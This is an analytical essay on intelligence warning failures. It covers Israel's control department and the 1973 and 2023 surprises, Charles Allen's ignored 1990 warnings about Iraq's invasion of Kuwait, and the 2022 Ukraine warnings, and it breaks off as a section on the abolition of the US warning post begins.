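Before the war of October 1973, Aman's analysts relied on a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. As Egypt still lacked these weapons, they concluded that there would be no war yet.

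Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, explain that Sadat wanted to draw Israel into a war of attrition it could not sustain and so force it to negotiate the return of the Sinai. The theory would have been reasonable if Egypt had wanted to defeat Israel, but Sadat could achieve this smaller aim without winning.

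Ephraim Kam, who later headed analysis at Aman, said the error began with the idea that the Arabs would not attack for another two or three years, and that analysts then fitted each new development to it. They interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as a precaution. The alert of spring 1973, which had ended without a war, seemed to support their view. Israel's political leaders shared it, so they had little reason to question what Aman told them.

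A few people disagreed. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the army's Southern Command, wrote in the first days of October that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass his papers on. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, also gave the government a correct warning, as Roll (2025) recounts in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*

### The Agranat Commission's remedies

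The commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, found that Aman's dominance over assessment was a primary cause of the failure. It wanted plural assessment, in which several agencies form their own judgements and leaders can compare them. Roll lists four recommendations:

- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the military
- a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, responsible for political analysis
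- an Aman that confined its research to military matters
- a new analysis unit in the Mossad

Hanauer and Connell also credit the commission with recommending the control department, though Roll's list does not include it. *Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a history published by the Israeli army's own press, traces the department to the same shock, along with the "different opinion" document, which lets analysts of any rank send a dissent to senior officers. Such a document might have allowed Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers to reach them.

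Most of the commission's larger changes did not last. Aman resisted losing its leading role. Zamir also blamed politics, saying that Shimon Peres and Yigal Allon, the defence and foreign ministers in 1974, did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence. The State Comptroller's *Aspects of the Relations Between the Research Bodies in the Intelligence Community* (1999) found that nobody had yet properly defined how the research bodies should divide their work.

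The control department was a much easier reform to accept because it cost little and took no powers away from Aman. That probably helps to explain why it survived. The CIA's managers had favoured similarly unthreatening options in 1974.

### How the department works

The department is part of Aman but is separate from the research division, which writes Aman's assessments. Its head has usually been a colonel, while a brigadier general runs the research division and a major general runs Aman. The person who challenges an assessment is therefore junior to the people who approved it. He does have good access to them. In 2006, for example, the department's head worked a few steps from the head of Aman.

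The best account of the department's work is *Control Through Four Stories*, a chapter by two former heads, Shmuel Even and Shlomo Kashi, and a former deputy head, Victor Israel. According to the chapter, the department issued many dozens of papers a year, mostly comments and alternative assessments, and only a handful were formal Ipcha papers. An Ipcha paper sets out the opposite of the prevailing view, with evidence and arguments, whether or not the head of the department believes it. If Aman's leaders find the opposite view plausible, they are supposed to re-examine their own.

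In 2008 Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, began requiring the research division to reply to each of these papers in writing. Either he or the head of the division also had to chair a discussion of each one. Ordinary control papers did not require a reply or a discussion.

Ideas for papers came from several sources. Yadlin asked for one on Egypt in 2010, while others began with an officer's own suspicions. Kashi preferred to start from a hypothesis and search the files for anything that fitted it, instead of waiting for reports to accumulate. *What Is Intelligence Control?*, another chapter of the army's book, admits that any fixed method is awkward for people whose job is to challenge fixed thinking.

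The department was never large, and it had to cover every subject that Aman did. By 2023 it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to an Israeli news report that Hanauer and Connell cite.

### The record before 2023

Even, Kashi and Israel warn that their stories are one-sided testimony. They chose most of the cases themselves, though they included one that the department got wrong. The table compares their cases with what happened.

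| Case | Prevailing view | Department's view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from Lebanon, 1998–2000 | Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, would carry its attacks into Israel | Attacks on Israel would fall for some years | Attacks along the border fell after May 2000; war came in 2006 |
| Anti-ship missiles, 2003 | Hezbollah had none | It probably had C-802 missiles | One hit an Israeli warship in July 2006 |
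| Syrian nuclear work, 2006 | Divided, with most experts sceptical of a reactor | Syria was only at an early research stage | Israel bombed a reactor in September 2007 |
| Egypt, 2010 | An orderly succession to President Mubarak | Public anger might erupt and the army might take over | Revolution in January 2011 |
| Syria, 2011 | President Assad would probably fall | He would survive | He fell in December 2024 |

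This is a respectable record for a few people. The last case is harder to judge now than when the three officers wrote, because Assad has since fallen, but he lasted more than thirteen years after Aman had expected him to go. The officers concede that the department was right partly for the wrong reasons, since Russia and Iran rescued him.

The missile case shows the department at its best. In April 2003 a class of naval intelligence officers taught by Kashi chose to discuss whether Hezbollah could threaten Israeli ships. They had no information that it could. Kashi asked them whether Iran made anti-ship missiles, whether it would refuse to give them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The answers suggested that either the collectors had missed the missiles or the analysts had misread information they already had.

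Kashi searched the files and found several reports that Hezbollah had C-802 missiles. He wrote to naval intelligence, whose officers drafted a reply but never sent it. They argued in the draft that Iran would not give such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist group. Kashi reviewed the question every month but did not press the navy. On 14 July 2006 a missile struck the *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four crew. Kashi's warning was specific and correct, and he had sent it to the right office, but he had no way to make anyone act on it.

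The department had plenty of opportunity to argue its case on Lebanon. Even's first Ipcha paper, in March 1998, argued that if Israel withdrew, Hezbollah and Syria would not provoke it to return, because they had sought the withdrawal for years. Aman's leaders discussed the paper several times and rejected it. Opponents objected that its argument rested on logic, with little supporting intelligence. The department eventually found its most receptive reader outside Aman, in the office of Prime Minister Ehud Barak, who had already decided to leave Lebanon.

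The research division circulated no reply to the 2010 paper on Egypt, and nobody held the required discussion, although the rule was only two years old and Yadlin himself had asked for the paper. One section head did invite the department to present it on 17 January 2011, eight days before the revolution began. When the analysts there asked the presenters what they themselves expected, they agreed with the division that an orderly succession was highly likely. They added only that the risk of upheaval was greater than the division allowed. Officers who argue a case they don't fully believe can weaken it considerably by giving their own view.

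Some of the best dissent came from line analysts. In January 2006 a major in Aman's technology section, whom the chapter calls Y., suggested that Syria was building a reactor near the Euphrates. He was afraid of looking ridiculous, so he labelled his paper "outside the box" and presented it as a kind of Ipcha paper, a form of dissent that the control department's example had made respectable. The department itself underestimated the Syrian programme. Even and colleagues acknowledge that a small office covering every subject can hardly match the depth of specialists.

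They also reject scoring the department by how often it was right. They point out that if it were usually more accurate than the research division, Aman should replace the division with it. They think a few correct challenges are enough to justify the department's negligible cost. That follows from the decision rule for warnings, but only if someone acts on those challenges. By their own account, the department rarely changed an assessment or a policy, and it was far worse at persuading than at analysing. They add that people also get used to warnings.

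The department is also said to keep analysts' thinking in healthy tension, but this is nearly impossible to test. Sternberg and colleagues report that many people, including heads of the research bodies, doubted the department's worth. They believe a culture of control will not exist without an institution for it, because people defend their own ideas. They thank Aharon Haliva, who was head of Aman on 7 October 2023, among others, for supporting the book.

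### Four warnings in September 2023

The public account of the department's warnings comes from one letter, which its head wrote on 3 December 2023. Israel's Channel 12 obtained it and broadcast extracts the next month. The details here come from The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which later studies repeat without confirming. The officer, whom Channel 12 did not name, had an obvious interest in showing that he had given warning, but he listed dates and audiences that his colleagues could check.

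| Date | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Written note | Decision-makers in the army and government |
| 26 September | Written note | The same |
| 26 September | Speech at an annual strategic assessment | Military intelligence |
| 27 September | Argument at a weekly debate | The head of Aman |

He argued that Aman was wrong to think Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, and that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

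The published extracts give no date, place, scale, method or probability for an attack. They also do not mention the training that Israeli soldiers could see across the border. In the headline of Channel 12's own story, as Hanauer and Connell cite it, he imagines "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is a much smaller threat than an invasion by several thousand men.

The extracts contain no sign that anyone answered him. Under the 2008 rule, he was entitled to a written reply and a discussion if either note was a formal Ipcha paper, but not if both were ordinary control papers.

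### What other Israelis had seen

Several other warnings came from people outside the department. Most of what is known about them also comes from leaks to Israeli journalists, and the accounts differ on some details.

In April 2022 Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, obtained a Hamas attack plan that Israelis called "Jericho Wall". The plan, as Stein describes it in *Bringing Politics Back In*, combined a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and machine guns on the border fence, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles who would capture outposts and villages. Haliva and several other senior officers were briefed on it and judged it far beyond Hamas's abilities. Commanders later claimed to have sent a report to the offices of the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister, but it apparently never reached the men themselves.

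Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, reported that Hamas fighters were training on a replica of an Israeli observation post. They also saw people studying the fence with maps and digging near it, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Superiors told one observer that the people were farmers, and a commander threatened another observer with a court-martial.

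Shortly before the attack, a soldier emailed senior intelligence officers to say that the training matched Jericho Wall and that the plan was no longer only on paper. Stein attributes the email to a border observer, but Hanauer and Connell attribute it to a sergeant in Unit 8200. The quoted texts are so similar that they must come from the same message. A lieutenant colonel had answered the sergeant's earlier warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me".

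Commanders did take one scare seriously. In late September, officers in Southern Command thought that Hamas might raid a few outposts and seize hostages around Yom Kippur, which fell on 24 and 25 September. According to Israeli press reports that Stein cites, they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused but sent extra battalions to the border and put the air force on alert. No raid came, and officers grew more confident that Hamas was afraid to fight. The army has denied that it received such warnings or considered a pre-emptive strike.

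If the press reports are right, the head of the control department issued three of his four warnings on the two days after that alarm had gone unconfirmed. The timing was very poor, since his readers had just seen Hamas do nothing, and some thought Israel's preparations had made it back down.

The last signs came during the night of 6 October, when Israeli intelligence noticed Hamas members switching on phones with Israeli SIM cards, which would work on Israeli networks after a border crossing. Hanauer and Connell report several dozen men, while Stein reports hundreds of phones. Analysts used SIM activity as an indicator, much as a watch centre would, but considered it weak because Hamas had activated cards before without attacking. One of Unit 8200's collection systems was also down from 11 p.m. that night until 5 a.m.

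Officers concluded that Hamas was exercising or, at worst, planning a small kidnapping, and sent a special team south. About three hours before the attack, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, ordered Aman to re-examine its information and question the assumption that Hamas did not want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. Aman had employed people to do alternative analysis for 49 years.

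### Why the department's warnings made no difference

The department had too few staff to test assessments of all the threats Israel faced, as Hanauer and Connell note, though they doubt that any amount of money would have persuaded leaders so attached to their beliefs. Its head reached the right conclusion about Hamas without more staff, but he may well have needed them to find evidence for it. As far as the extracts show, he offered only a theory about Hamas's motives. Kashi had found his missile reports by going back through the files, and a similar search in 2023 might have turned up the attack plan and the observers' reports.

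Readers may also have discounted the officer's warnings because disagreeing was his job. Experiments on assigned dissent and the department's experience over Egypt make this plausible. But he appears to have believed what he wrote, and warnings from the sergeant and the border observers had no more effect, although nobody had assigned them to disagree. So commanders would probably have dismissed his view whatever his job.

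A stronger complaint is that his warnings were too general. "A confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which Israelis had been through several times, and no commander could have used that to decide where to put his troops. Simple precautions were still possible. The army could have kept the September reinforcements on the border through the holidays, or Haliva could have asked for the sceptical review that Halevi ordered on the last night. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond on 7 October, said that even one hour's warning would have changed everything.

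Generality cannot fully explain why officers dismissed the warnings, because they also dismissed Jericho Wall, which was extremely specific. Stein divides the Israeli belief into two parts, that Hamas was deterred and that it was incapable of a large attack. The head of the control department had an argument against the belief in deterrence, but apparently no evidence of preparations. The sergeant and the observers had evidence that Hamas was acquiring the ability to attack, but officers could call this posturing as long as they were sure that Hamas did not want a war. The two sets of warnings would have been much harder to explain away together. Combining them was a natural task for a challenge unit, which is the best reason to think that a larger unit might have helped.

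Stein's own explanation puts more weight on political leaders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his allies preferred a contained Hamas in Gaza because it weakened the Palestinian Authority and made a Palestinian state less likely. A report that Hamas was deterred suited this policy, so they had no incentive to question it. In the summer of 2023, intelligence leaders warned that Israel's enemies saw its internal divisions as weakness and might go to war. Netanyahu discounted those warnings, which conflicted with his political plans, and let it be known that he expected future warnings to include detailed evidence.

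This fits the department's history well. Barak's office welcomed the dissent on Lebanon because it supported a withdrawal he already wanted. In 2023 similar dissent threatened a policy, and apparently nobody in power took it up. But political worldviews explain the final weeks less well. The attack plan apparently never reached Netanyahu, and officers did not tell him about the SIM cards in that night's consultations. The generals had their own reasons to believe Hamas was deterred, since it had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza.

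Even Aman's hierarchy had doubts. Amit Saar, the head of the research division, had drafted an emergency letter warning that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas saw an opportunity to attack. He had permission to send it to Netanyahu and the security cabinet after the holiday that fell on 7 October. Since a brigadier general with the whole research division behind him was also moving too slowly, it would be unfair to blame the outcome mainly on the design of Israel's challenge unit. A better-staffed unit might have made a more convincing case, but it would still have needed a commander willing to accept the burden of another precaution days after the previous one had seemed unnecessary.

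### The inquiries and the argument over who should warn

The army published findings from its internal inquiry in February 2025. As Roll summarises them, Aman believed that Hamas was deterred and that Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza, wanted quiet. These assumptions led officers to misread the signs. Contradictory information was available even in the last hours, but officers did not use it to question the assumptions or give warning.

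Israel's priorities made things worse, because for years it had devoted more intelligence effort to Lebanon and Iran than to Gaza. In May 2023 Southern Command's intelligence officer complained that Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza, but nobody corrected this. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published part of its own review in March 2025 and admitted similar failures.

It is hard for an army to investigate itself, as it is for an analyst to challenge his own paper. In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers under Sami Turgeman, a reserve major general, judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate and described a long-standing, systemic failure. The government had resisted an independent state commission like the Agranat Commission.

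These inquiries reflect an older dispute about whether soldiers should provide the national assessment at all. Israel is unusual among democracies in giving its military the leading role. Ten years before the October 1973 war, the Yadin-Sherf commission recommended a stronger Foreign Ministry research unit and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. After the Iraq war of 2003, a parliamentary inquiry recommended that the Mossad take over political intelligence and that Aman keep military warning. Another committee proposed an intelligence staff for the prime minister and cabinet.

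Defenders of the present arrangement reply that Israel's most urgent dangers are military, and that moving the work to a civilian body would be expensive. Roll thinks military culture is probably a poor setting for strategic intelligence, and attributes the lack of reform mainly to inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' indifference. He asks for a thorough examination of the question but does not call for Aman's replacement.

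The 2023 attack weakens the case that having several agencies assess the same threat prevents warning failures. In 1973 Aman alone was responsible for assessing Egypt and Syria. By 2023 it shared responsibility for Gaza with Shin Bet, but both agencies accepted the same view of Hamas. Roll adds that no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view. Agencies provide useful competition only if they start from different assumptions, and Aman and Shin Bet had absorbed the same ones from each other and from the government.

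Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, draws the more radical conclusion that Israel should rely on being able to defeat an attack even when warning fails. Roll considers it premature to give up on strategic intelligence, but the two positions are compatible, because a country can try to improve its warning and still keep enough troops on a dangerous border to survive a surprise attack.

The argument continued in September 2026, when Avi Benayahu wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *The next strategic Israeli surprise could be something other than a war* that in both 1973 and 2023 "what Israel believed shaped what it knew". *The Missing Voice*, Shapira's chapter in an Israeli army book on intelligence and the attack, blames a culture in which people silence or attack those with unusual opinions. She wants analysts to be able to speak and criticise safely.

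Sternberg and colleagues had already asked whether Israel should move the control department to the national level and establish it by law. A law could protect its staffing, which matters for so small an office. The benefit of moving it closer to the prime minister is less clear. By its head's account, his notes had already gone to the country's political leaders, and a move could take the department further from the raw reports it needed. Enforcing the 2008 rule, and extending it to any control paper that warns of war, would take almost no resources. In September 2023, this would at least have obliged someone to explain in writing why they thought the department was wrong.

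## How a warning reaches a decision-maker and what makes leaders act

In September 2023 the head of Israel's control department argued from Hamas's motives but apparently had little evidence of its preparations. In 1990 Charles Allen, the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, had satellite photographs. He warned twice that Iraq would attack Kuwait, gave a probability each time and took his case to the White House in person. The United States still did very little before Iraqi troops crossed the border early on 2 August.

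### From draft to decision

An analyst or a small staff drafts a warning, and coordinating the draft with other offices takes time. The National Intelligence Council prepared a memorandum on Iraq's intentions in late July 1990 and finished it on the 31st. Gordon and Trainor (1995) report in *The Generals' War* that copies were still waiting in the council's registry on 1 August. The council's vice chairman withdrew the memorandum after Iraq attacked.

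Agencies can also agree too easily. In 1989 they approved a national estimate of Iraq's foreign policy by telephone, because nobody thought it controversial enough for a meeting. They judged that Iraq was worn out by its long war with Iran and would rely on diplomatic pressure and subversion. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director at the time, later called the estimate sloppy and said senior people had not debated it.

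The writer also has to choose a form for the warning. A daily publication reaches many officials, but its other items divide their attention. CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990) led with Iraq, then covered the civil war in Liberia, housing for returning Soviet troops and China's trade surplus. A special memorandum stands out because it is rare. Military commands use numbered watch conditions, from IV for a potential threat to I for a clear and immediate one. A visit or telephone call is quickest and lets the official question the analyst, but it depends on the caller's contacts.

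Officials weigh a warning against everything else they have heard, often from people they know better. Even if they believe it, somebody still has to propose a response and commit money, military resources or political goodwill to it.

### Allen's two warnings

Allen had worked for the CIA for 32 years, and his record as a forecaster was mixed. He had helped write the reassuring Watch Report of October 1973. More recently, he had correctly doubted that the Afghan rebels would win quickly once Soviet troops left. In February and March 1990 he told the White House that a Soviet crackdown in Lithuania was imminent. By July none had come, and the warning looked wrong. He may only have been early, since Soviet troops stormed buildings in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, in January 1991.

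That month Iraq accused Kuwait of economic aggression for pumping too much oil and refusing to cancel Iraq's debts. On 21 July the director of the National Warning Staff telephoned Allen to say that the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had begun to reach Basra, near the Kuwaiti border.

A British military attaché who travelled from Kuwait City to Baghdad two days later counted 3,000 vehicles, some from civilian ministries, moving supplies towards Kuwait. Allen reasoned that a country short of cash would not disrupt its economy for a bluff. Grabo had reasoned similarly about Soviet supplies in 1968.

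On 25 July Allen issued a "warning of war" with a probability of 60%. Accounts differ on what the figure covered. Gordon and Trainor describe it as the chance that Iraqi forces would attack Kuwait. Richard Russell, in a 2002 article quoted in SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, writes that Allen put the chance of "a military operation of some sort" at more than 60%. Allen also stressed that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of Kuwait. A raid on an oilfield would count as "a military operation of some sort", so a reader who expected only a raid could accept the figure without much alarm.

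The next day Allen took an imagery analyst to see Richard Haass, the senior Middle East official on the National Security Council staff. The analyst showed Haass how large the build-up was and how fast it had grown, but this did not change his mind. Haass writes in *War of Necessity, War of Choice* that he shared the prevailing view that Iraq was trying to bully Kuwait over oil, "much to the consternation of Charlie Allen".

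New photographs on the morning of 1 August showed that Iraq had moved tanks and artillery close to the border overnight and flown ground-attack aircraft to southern airfields. Allen issued a "warning of attack" and raised the probability to at least 70%, a figure that only Gordon and Trainor report. He told Haass that Iraq would attack by the end of the day. He also had an aide to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pulled out of a NATO briefing. Then he alerted Richard Clarke at the State Department. Clarke called Robert Kimmitt, the department's senior official that day, and Kimmitt convened a meeting of senior officials from several departments.

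Haass recalls that by late afternoon they had agreed that President George H. W. Bush should appeal directly to Saddam Hussein. Haass went to the White House, where he and the President were discussing how to reach Saddam when Kimmitt called to say that the embassy in Kuwait had heard shooting in the streets.

### What the agencies and Arab leaders said instead

The CIA wrote in its daily of 25 July that Iraq "probably is not bluffing", although many officials dismissed the Iraqi build-up as a bluff and the agencies are usually said to have done the same. It expected Iraq to begin with a limited attack to put more pressure on Kuwait. It thought Saddam "almost certainly" feared that anything broader would bring in the United States, but added that the force on the border would be able to do whatever he decided.

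The Defense Intelligence Agency's own chronology shows that the agency's publications were milder than the messages Walter Lang, its senior officer for the Middle East, was sending to its director. The table compares the individual officers' warnings with the published or coordinated judgements.

| Date in 1990 | Allen and Lang | Agencies' assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Lang: Iraqi activity is "not a rehearsal" | Defense Intelligence Agency: significant force is unlikely, small incursions possible |
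| 25 July | Allen: 60% chance of an attack | CIA: a limited operation is the likely first move. Defense Intelligence Agency: Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but is unlikely to use force |
| 27 July | Lang tells Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq will invade | Defense Intelligence Agency: tensions are subsiding |
| 30–31 July | Lang: Iraq is not bluffing and could also take eastern Saudi Arabia | National Intelligence Council: an attack is likely without quick concessions, but not one on most or all of Kuwait |
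| 1 August | Allen: at least 70% | Defense Intelligence Agency: watch condition I, invasion imminent |

No US command or agency had ever declared watch condition I before a conflict began. It did so only hours ahead of this one.

The assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its last war explains much of the right-hand column. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002), the veteran CIA analyst Jack Davis reviewed several critiques of the agency's work. In one, a former head of CIA analysis observed that analysts had relied on this assumption for a year when they said Iraq was unlikely to go to war soon. They rarely examined it or acknowledged how much depended on it. Iraq owed about $80 billion and had few jobs for demobilised soldiers, so its need to recover also gave it a motive to seize a rich neighbour's wealth.

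Arab leaders were even more reassuring. As late as 31 July, King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt told Washington that Saddam was only blustering, according to a memoir by James Baker, then secretary of state, quoted in Mitzel's *When Will We Listen?* (1997). Saudi Arabia's ambassador to Washington left for his summer holiday. Kuwait's own rulers thought Iraq was bluffing and partly stood down their army on 26 July.

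Saddam also seemed to have promised not to invade Kuwait. April Glaspie, the US ambassador in Baghdad, met him on 25 July and later testified that he had done so "in very clear terms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*. Her cables, as Gordon and Trainor describe them, record a weaker promise that nothing would happen before Iraq and Kuwait held talks, or afterwards if the Kuwaitis "give us some hope". The talks collapsed on 1 August.

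### Why no decision followed

Allen told Mitzel in 1996 that he could not stop the administration from relying on the Arab leaders' personal assessments, even though Iraq had gathered far more troops than it needed to seize an oilfield. He also thought analysts tended to dismiss a sudden change of policy as irrational, or to miss it because they looked at events through their own country's policy. Since October 1989, Bush had tried to moderate Iraq through trade and diplomacy, and accepting Allen's warning meant accepting that this policy had failed.

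There was no shortage of measures to consider. Planners at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Gulf, drew up four:

- hurry an aircraft carrier towards the region
- move ships loaded with tanks and other Marine equipment to Saudi Arabia
- send fighters to Saudi Arabia
- station armed bombers on Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean

They sent the list to the Joint Chiefs and heard no more about it. Kimmitt suggested moving the carrier, and Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, suggested moving the ships, but neither pressed the White House. Powell distrusted civilians who wanted to deploy forces without a clear idea of what would follow, and he later admitted that he "did not leap on it".

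On 28 July, Bush sent Saddam a three-paragraph message saying that his administration "continues to desire better relations with Iraq". Pentagon officials wanted a tougher message, but this one went out before they could draft an alternative.

The one deployment that did go ahead shows how important a request from the host country was. On 24 July two American tanker aircraft arrived in the United Arab Emirates, which Iraq had also threatened and which had asked for them. Even this annoyed the Saudi ambassador. Kuwait made no such request in 1990. It had asked for help in 1961, when Iraq first claimed the newly independent country, and British troops arrived before any Iraqi attack. Nobody can be sure that Iraq would have attacked in 1961, so the warning Britain acted on was never confirmed.

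American forces probably stayed at home more because leaders expected an attack to do little damage than because they doubted one would come. By 1 August General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of Central Command, expected Iraq to attack, but he thought it would stop after taking an oilfield and an island. He later recalled answering "not a damn thing" when someone asked what the United States would do in that case, because he thought the world would not care.

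Under the decision rule for warnings, a 60% chance of attack justifies any measure that would avert a loss of more than about 1.7 times its cost. Allen's probability was easily high enough to justify moving a carrier, if officials had believed the move might save Kuwait. But most of them were thinking of a border raid, for which the rule would justify much less. Leaders made a similar mistake before September 2001, when they expected an attack but badly underestimated the possible loss.

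It is less clear whether any of the four measures would have worked. Iraqi officials summoned Glaspie and the Emirati ambassador at midnight over the tankers, so even a small deployment got Baghdad's attention. It is unknown whether a carrier would have changed Saddam's mind, and one sent on 26 July might not have arrived in time.

### Ukraine, 2021–22

In October 2021 the heads of the ordinary US intelligence agencies and the armed forces told President Joe Biden that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. By then the United States no longer had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Biden followed the subject closely from the start. In early November he sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to tell Russian leaders what the Americans knew. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed the NATO allies the same month.

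The warnings were specific because they described a plan as well as a build-up. In early December American officials told The Washington Post that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops for early 2022. In January and February they disclosed Russian schemes to stage a pretext, including one to make a fake video of an atrocity. On 22 January the British government named a politician Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that an invasion could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, probably with air and missile strikes and possibly a rapid assault on Kyiv.

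One detail, the date, was wrong. Press reports had given 16 February as a likely date for the invasion, and when it passed quietly, Russian officials mocked the forecast. Russia invaded eight days later. The false alarm did little lasting damage, perhaps because it was brief and commercial satellite pictures still showed the Russian troops in place.

Britain and the Baltic states broadly accepted the American view, but France and Germany did not. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told Le Monde that March that the Americans had been right. He said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the day of the invasion and had to leave by road.

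Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained publicly in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He began calling up reservists only two days before the attack. He reasonably feared wrecking the economy for nothing, and he may have prepared more in private than he admitted.

The sceptics could see the same troops as everyone else and disagreed mainly about intentions. They were right that an invasion would go badly for Russia, just as analysts in 1973 were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel. Both groups wrongly concluded that Russian and Egyptian leaders would see it that way too. The Americans were right about intentions but greatly overrated the Russian army, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days.

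Leaders who believed the warnings acted on them. Britain began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in mid-January. The United States sent arms, reinforced NATO's eastern members and prepared sanctions with its allies. These measures did not stop the invasion, but they left Ukraine better armed and its supporters better prepared to respond.

### What the theories predict for a body that only warns

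The summer of 1990 fits a pattern that Richard Betts, an American political scientist, had described a decade earlier. *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) argues that victims of sudden attacks have usually had warning, but their leaders hesitate because the signs are ambiguous, earlier alarms were not followed by attacks, and mobilising is expensive and might provoke the enemy. Betts had argued in 1978 that reorganising intelligence could do little about this, because each remedy, such as issuing warnings more readily or appointing an official dissenter, introduces errors of its own.

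On Betts's view, a separate warning unit can help only at the margins. Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait supports him almost completely. The information was available, and the head of the office responsible for interpreting it did so correctly, but leaders did not act on his warning. In 2022 the American government believed its own warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, which Betts would have thought unusual. The invasion still surprised much of Europe, although Washington had warned of it for months. The American success also did not depend on a special warning organisation.

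Erik Dahl, who studied both failures and successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), is more hopeful about prevention but not about strategic warning. He found that leaders act when they receive precise tactical intelligence and are already receptive to it. They often ask for more strategic warning but seldom act on it. Proctor notes that the cases in the Norwegian collection generally support him. A unit that gives only strategic warning should therefore expect leaders to receive its work politely but make few decisions based on it.

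Haass behaved as Dahl's theory predicts. He did nothing on 26 July, when Allen told him that war was likely, but rushed to the President on 1 August, when an attack was hours away. By then the only option left was a telephone call. If leaders wait for tactical detail before they act, a warning unit can persuade them only when it is too late for its advice to be of much use.

In Ukraine the Americans avoided this problem because they had learned the plan itself, which gave them tactical detail months ahead. Few warning units will be so lucky, and even with that detail and a receptive president, the Americans did not prevent the attack. Dahl's theory probably works best for terrorist plots, where the police can arrest the plotters, and less well for attacks by large armies, which only their own government can call off.

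*Warning About War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer and colleagues, treats warning as an attempt to persuade, and argues that its success depends partly on the source's standing with the person being warned. This is a problem for a unit whose only job is warning, because its members have few chances to earn a leader's trust between crises.

Allen was at a disadvantage. He had a tiny staff, had recently raised a false alarm over Lithuania, and still had enemies from the Iran-Contra scandal, in which he had worked out that a White House aide was diverting money from secret arms sales. A king and a president whom Bush knew personally took the opposing view. But standing cannot be the whole explanation, because Lang, his agency's senior expert on the region, had no more success.

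The reception of the 2022 warnings also fits Meyer's theory. American officials gave the British and French much the same warning, but only the British believed it. Many Europeans remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. British officials also saw more of the underlying intelligence, though, so it is hard to tell how much of their belief came from trust in the Americans and how much from the evidence.

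Davis argues that analysts have to warn early enough for leaders to act and credibly enough to make them want to. Hard evidence makes a warning credible, but it tends to come late. A warning unit should therefore expect leaders to ignore its early warnings and believe its late ones. Allen's two memoranda, written a week apart, fit this pattern closely. The first left time to act but did not convince Haass, and by the time of the second, Haass had seen enough evidence to be convinced without it.

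American and British officials eased this trade-off in 2022 by publishing secret intelligence, which gained them some credibility early on but risked exposing their sources. A small warning staff could not have done this alone, because it usually has no power to declassify what other agencies have collected. This is a practical reason why close presidential attention mattered so much.

Two cases are too few to decide between these theories, especially since the Americans had about four months' notice in one and two weeks in the other. But all four theories imply that a body that only warns is unlikely to get a leader to act unless the leader has already begun to worry.

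Davis suggests that once leaders take a warning seriously, analysts should help them examine measures to deter the attack or limit the damage. In 1990, it would have been worth starting this work earlier. Allen's 60% estimate and Central Command's four options were available in Washington before the invasion, but apparently nobody put them in the same paper, along with the cost of each measure and the possible loss of all of Kuwait. Allen would have had to avoid recommending any of the four options, but such a paper would at least have given Bush a decision to make while there were still several days left.

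## The National Intelligence Officer for Warning and its abolition in 2011

The United States abolished the office of the National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 2011, after 33 years. The office's best-known work was Charles Allen's warnings about Kuwait. When it closed, officials described warning as the job of every analyst. Specialists still disagree about whether this shared the responsibility among analysts or left nobody responsible.

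### Why Turner created the post

Before 1978, use of the Alert Memorandum, the agencies' formal notice of a potential crisis, depended on each Director's interest. *The Alert Memorandum*, an article in a National Security Agency journal, counts about 24 of them between September 1974 and August 1976, with none in eight of those months. The agencies then issued none for more than two years. The post of special assistant for strategic warning, which dated from 1975, had also become dormant.

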